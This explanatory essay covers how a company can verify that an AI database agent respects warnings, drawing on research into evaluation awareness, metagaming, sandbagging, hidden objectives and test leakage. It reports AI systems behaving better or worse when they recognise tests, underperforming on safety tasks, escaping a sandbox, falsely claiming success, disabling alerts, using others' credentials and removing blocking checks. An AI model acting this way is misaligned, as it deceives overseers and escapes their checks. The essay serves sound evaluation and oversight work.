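4. The grading measures the safety property itself, and not something that usually goes along with it.

If all four premises are true, the live agent has the property, within the sample's margin of error. Running more cases narrows that margin but doesn't make the premises any more certain. If a company is 90% sure of each premise and its doubts are independent, it is only about 66% sure of all four, however many cases it runs. If a premise is false, the agent may still be safe, but the company lacks good grounds for saying so.

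### Is the tested system the deployed one?

No test away from the live system reproduces it exactly. The sandbox has an invented database, a closed network and a script in place of the person who approves commands. The agent reads output from all three, so any of them could affect what it does next. Someone may also have changed the live system since the test.

The company needs only the weaker premise that none of the differences affects whether the agent stops. For settings, a program can check this automatically by comparing *hashes* of the instructions, tool list, permissions and filter settings in the test and live systems. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the original changes. The program blocks the test if any pair of hashes differs without a recorded reason.

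When a part of the test differs from the live system on purpose, a hash can't show whether the difference matters, but the company can vary the simulated version and see whether the result changes. For example, the approval script could answer within a second in half the tasks and after an hour in the other half. If the agent stops equally often in both halves, the real approver's speed probably doesn't matter much.

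A supplier's test results carry over to the live system less well than those of the company deploying the model. A model may stop at every warning in the supplier's harness, but a customer's harness may shorten long tool output and cut the warning off. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes covering more deployment harnesses and longer interactions as work still under way.

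### Do the test situations resemble real demands?

*External validity* is how far a result holds outside the conditions that produced it, such as with other tasks, users or settings. Safety tests have weak external validity because people write them with particular failures in mind. OpenAI acknowledges that this skews traditional tests towards contexts where misbehaviour has already occurred, so they are less informative about how often it happens across all real use. The long-running model that broke out of its sandbox to enter a public contest had gone through tests of this kind.

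The mismatch between the test and the live system can also make an agent look worse than it is. When Anthropic's researchers find an alarming transcript in an audit, they ask whether a similar set-up could plausibly arise in deployment before deciding how worried to be.

Even a test made entirely of realistic cases can mislead if it has them in the wrong proportions. Suppose the database agent stops at 99% of warnings in short tasks and 90% in long ones. If nine tenths of the test tasks are short, it scores 98.1%. If only half of the real tasks are short, it stops at 94.5% of real warnings, so its real failure rate is 5.5%, almost three times the 1.9% measured in the test. The company can correct for this by weighting the result for each kind of task by how common that kind is in its logs, as in importance sampling, but it must add new cases for any kind the test lacks.

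The company has too few real warnings to check its test against them, but it can check the test on a more common behaviour. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, searched 8,600 real coding sessions for severe cases of misrepresenting success and evading monitoring. Each appeared in about 2% of sessions. Some agents, for example, claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work when it hadn't. The database company could count exaggerated claims of success in its own logs and in its sandbox. If the rate is 2% in the logs and 20% in the sandbox, something about the sandbox is changing the agent's behaviour, and the company should find out what before it trusts the sandbox on warnings. Matching rates would be only mildly encouraging, because the agent could still treat warnings differently.

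### Does recognising a test change the behaviour?

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a clear example of a system that behaved differently in tests than in normal use. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of fitting about 482,000 cars with software that detected the official laboratory test from the steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the emissions controls in full during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

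Regulators had tested the real cars and measured the exhaust correctly. They could have repeated the laboratory test every month and got the same clean result. The deception came to light after researchers at West Virginia University drove cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote that switch deliberately, but a language model may acquire something similar without anyone intending it, if it learns to tell tests from real use and behaves differently in each.

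In 2025, models could already tell tests from real use fairly well. Needham and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools. Synthetic web pages and telltale formatting made many tests recognizable. The models also answered "test" too often, mistaking some real use for tests.

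A model that can answer that question when prompted may not do so unprompted, or change its behaviour based on the answer. Two experiments from 2025 looked at the effect on behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by the head of Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, describes one of them. Researchers removed statements that the model was in a test from its written reasoning, and covert misbehaviour increased.

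Anthropic ran a similar experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, suppressing the internal activity that marks a situation as a test. According to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, mentions of testing fell from about 80% of runs to 0–40%, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to 1–9%. Suppressing part of a model's activity can affect its behaviour in other ways, so reduced test recognition may not explain the whole rise. Still, both experiments suggest a problem like Volkswagen's, with models behaving somewhat better when they treated a situation as a test.

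### Reasoning about the grader

Recognising a test is one form of *metagaming*, which *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario, such as how someone will grade the answer. The word comes from tabletop games, where players metagame by using knowledge their characters couldn't have. A model can also metagame in real use, for example by following a rule only because a monitor might catch a violation, and it might then break the rule where it believes nobody is watching.

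The model may also correctly recognise a safety test but wrongly infer that the grader rewards following instructions, even dangerous ones.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied a stage in the training of o3, an OpenAI model, that taught it to solve hard problems before any safety training. Over that stage, the share of safety-test runs in which o3 mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no safety tests. They attribute the rise to the fact that thinking about how one will be graded helps in getting high grades of any sort.

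Incentives also affected this kind of reasoning. In one test, it grew more common over the training stage when the researchers told the model that a high score would block its release, but not when they told it that a low score would.

A company can't rely on reading the agent's reasoning to find out whether this is happening. In a test of whether o3 would falsify records, metagaming appeared in 54.9% of runs after that training stage but in only 2.7% with the released model, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have become honest, or it may have stopped writing such thoughts down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say on OpenAI's research blog that they are still working on a way to tell which. In another test, metagaming and misbehaviour both increased, so metagaming doesn't always go with better behaviour.

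Probing a model's activations can partly reveal whether it recognises a test when it doesn't say so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts in all six open models studied, with an AUC above 0.7, which is well short of reliable. Even a model that often recognises tests may not behave differently in them. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 37 open models detected tests, how much their behaviour changed and how easily testers could control the effect. Only 1 of 15 correlations among these measures was statistically significant, and the paper concludes that no single awareness score is a good guide to safety in real use. An operator who wants to know whether its agent behaves differently in tests therefore has to compare the agent's behaviour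 in tests with its behaviour in deployment.

### OpenAI's comparison of tests with real use

In November 2026 OpenAI published such a comparison for a property very close to the database agent's. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares decisions in a safety test with comparable decisions in real use. In the test, an agent on a long task meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. A model's *evaluation-production gap* is the difference between its rate of safe behaviour in the test and in comparable real use.

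Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. The real-use cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The models' reasoning mentioned being in a test in 57.0–83.7% of test runs and 4.6–23.5% of real-use cases.

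What the models believed about the purpose of the test was closely linked to the result:

| What the model took the test to be about | Share of runs in which it respected the warning |
|---|---|
| Respecting warnings (correct) | 61.3% |
| Resisting prompt injection (wrong) | 22.8% |
| All test runs | 46.1% |

*Prompt injection* is an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page, to get the agent to obey them. An agent that resists the attack ignores the planted text and carries on with the user's task. The success rate is probably low because models treat the warning as planted text and ignore it, which would be the right response to a real injection.

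Such a link could have another cause, since a confusing warning might lead a model both to suspect an injection and to carry on regardless. So Hsu and Arnesen also changed what they told the models. Adding only that the agent was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Stating the test's aim made a large difference, and the results moved in opposite directions depending on whether the stated aim was correct. The models with the largest gaps also named a wrong aim most often.

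This is a particular problem for re-verification, because a score can change when only the guessing has changed. Suppose every run fell into one of the two groups in the table. An overall score of 46.1% would then mean that the models guessed correctly in about 60% of runs. If a new version guessed correctly in 80% of runs and otherwise behaved the same, its score would rise to about 54%. The operator would record an eight-point improvement, although the agent might treat real warnings no differently.

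The study's test cases only approximately match the real ones, and testers tend to write harder situations than ordinary work produces, which would lower the test scores whatever the models believed. The intervention shows that stating an aim changes test results, but not how much of the gap comes from mistaken aims. The study also covered only six models, and all its real cases came from one product.

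The test was still useful for comparing models. OpenAI reports that models with better test scores also tended to respect warnings more often in real use. So a company might use a test like this to choose between two versions of its agent, without relying much on the score to estimate the real failure rate.

In ordinary real-world chats, GPT-5.2 almost never mentioned a safety test, but some of these models did so in nearly a quarter of real cases involving a warning. The models and methods differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but a real warning evidently looks more like a test than an everyday request does. Mistaking a real situation for a test can itself cause harm. Claude Opus 4.7 took a real company for part of an exercise, and an agent may similarly take a real production database for part of a test and delete it.

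### Why worse behaviour in tests is poor reassurance

Hsu and Arnesen found worse behavior in tests than elsewhere, the reverse of what people who worry about models recognizing tests usually expect. If this were always so, test results would understate a model's safety, and a company could accept a good score without further checks.

The 2025 experiments, which used different models and examined different kinds of misbehaviour, found the opposite. The reversed gap also seems to depend partly on models guessing the test's aim wrongly, and later models may guess better. As the wrong guesses disappear, test scores will rise towards the rate in real use and could pass it. An average over ordinary coding work also reveals little about a model with a reason to hide something, because that model would want to guess the aim correctly and behave accordingly.

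A model can behave very differently when a grader is visible. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment from August 2026 in which researchers deliberately damaged a version of Claude, nicknamed Hacker Opus, by training it on the worst tasks they could find, which encouraged cheating. The model cheated enthusiastically on graded tasks but, like the normal version, refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. It did such things only when a prompt told it that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible.

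That is the opposite of the Volkswagen pattern, because the model behaves well in real use and badly in tests. It would still be dangerous in practice. Coding agents regularly work with automated checks that mark their work as passed or failed, so much of such a model's real use would resemble a graded task.

The way a task is framed may change a model's behavior without any sign of this in its written reasoning. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes an OpenAI report on matched coding tasks, presented to GPT-6 Astra as either safety research or capabilities work. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden grading items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. OpenAI had already noticed the problem in real work, where Astra's written reasoning in most sessions contained no obvious decision to do less. Marcus Williams said there was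 no evidence that the underperformance was strategic, and suggested that the model finds such tasks dubious but doesn't want to refuse openly. By giving the same work two different labels, OpenAI could measure the effect without knowing its cause or relying on the model's account of itself.

### What Anthropic reports, and what it leaves out

Anthropic accepts that its test results are weaker evidence when models recognise that they are being tested. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company's 2026 Risk Report says that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and may understand better than expected how people monitor them. The report also considers *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, perhaps to make its release more likely or to reduce monitoring. Anthropic is making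 its tests more realistic, but it admits that its methods for measuring whether models recognise them are imperfect.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, argues that the company reports the wrong quantity. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with access to the model's internals review the transcripts of its automated behaviour audit. In 43% of them, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this shape a real choice. The figures for Claude Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36%, 35% and 32%. But cheema found little or no estimate of how the choices changed, in either direction or size.

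The criticism is fair, and the same doubt applies to the Siren results. If recognition shaped the model's choices in 43% of audit transcripts, readers need to know whether it made the model safer, more reckless or just more talkative. Hsu and Arnesen's results make it risky to assume that it made the model safer.

cheema uses *evaluation invariance* for the quality that would solve the problem, which is behaving the same whether or not one believes one is in a test. Anthropic's published principles for Claude ask for this. A model with that quality could recognise every test without spoiling any of them.

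### Checks for the database agent

The company can measure part of this directly. It takes each sandbox task and runs it in four versions that differ by one sentence in the agent's instructions:

- nothing about testing
- a statement that this is a test
- a statement that this is a test of whether the agent respects warnings
- a statement that this is a test of whether the agent resists planted instructions

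If the agent stops equally often in all four versions, its beliefs about testing probably have little effect on this property. If it stops in 99% of runs that state the test's correct aim and 70% of runs that state a wrong one, the company should treat the result from the plain version as uncertain and check what the agent thought each run was testing. The company can't reliably add a fifth version in which the agent believes it is in real use, because the agent may not believe it when told that the situation is real.

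More realistic test cases also help, as Williams and colleagues showed with replayed chats. For agents, the simulated tools are the weak point. According to Infobae, OpenAI warned that a model can detect inconsistencies in invented tool responses even when the conversation is genuine.

Measuring the gap between test and live results, as Hsu and Arnesen did, is the closest equivalent to driving the car on an ordinary road with instruments in the boot. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point gap, say between 50% and 60%, the company would need about 390 test cases and 390 real warnings. It gets only two warnings a year, so it will never collect enough. A supplier with 20,000 warnings a year could collect them in about a week, so the company should ask its supplier for the gap as well as the test score.

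### Does the grading measure the property itself?

*Construct validity* is how well a test measures what it claims to measure. Suppose the company's grader searches the transcript for a sentence such as "I will not proceed without approval". That measures only whether the agent writes the sentence, and an agent can write it and then proceed without approval.

Agents quite often break a rule they have just stated correctly. Sečkár's blog post *Agentické systémy porušujú bezpečnostné pravidlá, ktoré tesne predtým samy uviedli*, written with AI assistance, describes REDAgentBench, a test from Alibaba Cloud and three universities with 1,661 attacks on agents that have files, email and banking tools. The researchers counted a violation only if it appeared in the services' own logs, for example as a money transfer. In 510 of 2,846 confirmed violations, or 18%, the agent had correctly stated the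 rule before breaking it. In 156 of those 510, it had also acknowledged that the step was forbidden or beyond its authority. These figures come from one Alibaba model, and another Alibaba model judged whether the agent had stated the rule, so the rate may differ elsewhere. A grader that read only the transcript could have passed many of these runs.

An agent's own account of its finished work is not reliable evidence of what it did. Zhang describes an agent that failed to convert one of a set of software tests, deleted it, and then announced with a green tick that it had converted the set. The company's own records of what happened in the sandbox are a more reliable basis for grading.

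A grader that reads the right logs can still miss failures. The company can estimate how many by planting known failures among the transcripts. If it plants 50 and the grader finds 45, the grader catches about 90% of failures of that kind. A clean result on 200 tasks then counts as a clean result on only 180, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1.5% to about 1.7%. If the grader caught only half, the limit would double to 3%.

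The company should also mix in harmless commands that the agent ought to carry out, and report how often it does so alongside how often it respects warnings. An agent that halts at every step would respect every warning but get nothing done. Its users would soon tell it to stop asking, or give it broader permissions so that they could finish their work.

### Hidden objectives

Even a well-graded test can't verify a property that behaviour can't reveal. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that laws and policies now ask developers to support some claims about such properties, including the claim that a model has no hidden objectives. A model that successfully hides an objective throughout a test leaves the same record as a model that never had one, however well the test is written.

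Suppose the company thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that its agent is hiding a willingness to delete data. If an agent hiding this recognises every test and behaves well, it is as certain to pass as an honest one. Passing the test therefore leaves the company's estimate at 1 in 20, however many cases the test includes.

But perfect hiding is a strong assumption. Suppose a hiding agent fails to recognise one test case in ten and misbehaves in each of those. Its chance of getting through 50 independent cases without a failure is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so a clean result reduces the company's estimate of the chance that its agent is hiding from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 3,700. A test can therefore be informative even if the agent recognises most of the cases. This calculation assumes that the cases are independent. If all 50 contain the same unconvincing token, the agent may recognise all of them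 at once, and the estimate goes back to 1 in 20. Fifty cases spread across ten differently built sandboxes are therefore more informative here than 5,000 in one. The calculation also fails if the agent behaves well whenever it is unsure whether it is being tested.

Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests as sufficient for showing that a model has some ability, or for setting bounds on bias and robustness, but not for showing that something is absent. This helps the database company, because "The agent stops at warnings like these" is close to the kind of claim that tests can support. The company should not write on the certificate that the agent would stop even if it were sure that nobody would find out, because that is much closer to a claim about hidden objectives.

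They want regulators to limit the weight they give to behavioural evidence and to add evidence from inside the model. They cite probes that caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They concede that these methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap, and that outside evaluators rarely get the access they need. Probes can also stop working after an update, which makes repeated checks harder.

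Anthropic tries not to rely solely on behaviour in tests. Its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 makes separate claims, including one about what Anthropic would expect anyway, given its experience with earlier models and what the training rewards, and one based on the alignment assessment itself. Another claim is that the model cannot undermine that assessment, with sections on test recognition, the model's ability to commit sabotage and whether its written reasoning is faithful. This structure is sensible, because finding no hidden objectives is more reassuring if the model lacks the skill to hide them. However, the argument weakens as models become more skilled, as does Google DeepMind's safety case.

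### Why a fixed test ages

Everything so far would apply to a single test. Re-verification repeats the test, and the repetition gradually undermines it.

One cause is that test tasks leak into training data. Each time the company runs its 200 tasks on a rented model, it sends them to the supplier, who may keep them unless the contract forbids it. A later version trained on that material may have learned the answers. Published tests leak faster because developers collect training text from across the internet. Testers sometimes put a *canary string*, a long random code, in their files so that developers can filter those files out. If a model can complete the code from its first half, the file was probably in its training data, but a model that can't may still have been trained on the tasks.

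Well-meant repairs have a similar effect. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that developers turn misbehaviour caught in real use into new tests, then improve their models until they pass. Misbehaviour that monitors can't catch never becomes a test, so this process could favour models that misbehave only where they won't be caught. The harm would build up slowly while test scores improved.

A test environment that one generation of models finds realistic may look artificial to the next. OpenAI writes that more capable models are better at noticing synthetic data, inconsistent tool responses and obstacles that seem deliberately placed. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra. It performed about as well as its predecessor on most alignment tests. thezvi interprets the similar scores as a decline,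 arguing that tests become more misleading over time. That inference goes a little far, since recognizing a test can lower a score as well as raise it, but similar scores are weaker evidence that nothing has changed when the newer model shows more signs of recognizing tests.

So the March test may still run without errors in December but measure something else. The company would see only a stable or slowly improving score.

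### Fresh, held-back and rotated cases

Writing new tasks for each round avoids most of this, but then the company can't tell whether a lower score reflects a worse agent or harder tasks. Keeping the old tasks preserves the comparison, but they become less useful as they age. A workable compromise is to keep some tasks for several rounds, replace the rest each time, and hold back a reserve that no model has seen.

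With both kinds of case in hand, the company can check for ageing directly. It runs the old and new versions of the agent on tasks it has used since March and on fresh ones. The scores might look like this:

| | Tasks used since March | Fresh tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 94% | 93% |
| New version | 99% | 93% |

The old version scored about the same on both sets, so the fresh tasks are a fair comparison. The new version scored five points higher than the old one on the tasks already in use, but no higher on the fresh ones. Most likely it has learned or recognised the old tasks, and the company should retire them. A difference of this size could easily be due to chance with 200 tasks in each of the four cells, but chance would be an unlikely explanation with 1,000.

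This check requires the old version, which the supplier may have withdrawn. The company can instead keep an unchanged copy of a model with public weights and run it on every new set of tasks. If that model's score stays the same, the difficulty of the tasks has probably stayed the same. This comparison is approximate, because tasks that are hard for one model may be easy for another.

Held-back cases lose their value the first time they run on a hosted model. A company with 1,000 in reserve that uses 100 every quarter will run out in two and a half years. It makes sense to use them where a mistake would do the most harm, such as on a new model about to receive access to production, and to test small edits with the older tasks. When the company writes replacements, it should vary the names, the folder layout and how the token appears as well as the wording of the task, because a model could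 recognise any of these, and a new story won't disguise an unconvincing token.

New test cases do not fix poor construct validity, because a grader that measures the wrong thing will also measure it on every new task.

### How OpenAI combines its evidence

*How we measure alignment* describes three kinds of evidence, which fail in different ways. Fixed tests let OpenAI compare models and notice when an old problem returns, but they cover only known failures in chosen environments. Observation of training and real use covers situations that nobody designed, including some that a tester would be unlikely to invent. In one internal case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent switched off security alerts because they also went through Slack.

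OpenAI also gives AI agents a large amount of computing power and has them search for misbehaviour in another model. Infobae reports that these auditors found models using other people's credentials to finish tasks, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records without telling the user. The auditors can find a failure that would take years to show up in ordinary use. But RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* notes that their findings depend on their methods, access and resources, and don't show how common the problem is in real use.

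The database company can arrange its own evidence in a similar way. The fixed tasks detect a change between versions. The log of real warnings, however short, shows whether the tasks resemble real demands. If skilled people or other agents spend a few days each year trying to make the company's agent delete something, they will find failures that neither the tasks nor the log would contain. When these sources disagree, the company learns about its tests as well as its agent. For example, if the auditors get the agent to delete a database within an hour, but it has passed the fixed tasks for a year, the fixed tasks need replacing.

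HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も* reports that OpenAI thinks evidence that justified trust in one generation of models may not be enough for the next, even if that evidence combines several methods.

### Outsiders who test the tests

Nearly all the evidence about how well OpenAI's tests predict real behaviour comes from OpenAI, because only OpenAI has both the tests and the logs. In November 2026 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, agreed to examine the tests on site at OpenAI. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, to assess how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score without doing what the task intended.

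Transluce has far more access than outside evaluators usually get, including the models' unedited reasoning, many transcripts from training and testing, some unpublished evaluations and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. An outsider could use such material to check whether a grader's verdicts match what an agent did, or to count how often a model guessed the purpose of a test. Transluce takes no payment and controls its report's conclusions.

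The terms restrict it in other ways. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access and can ask for non-public information to be removed from the report. Transluce says it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. A more complete assessment is due in early 2027.

Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. These may include OpenAI's newest, and each generation so far has been better at recognising tests. The public will therefore learn how well the tests work on models already in use, but only the committee will see the findings on unreleased ones.
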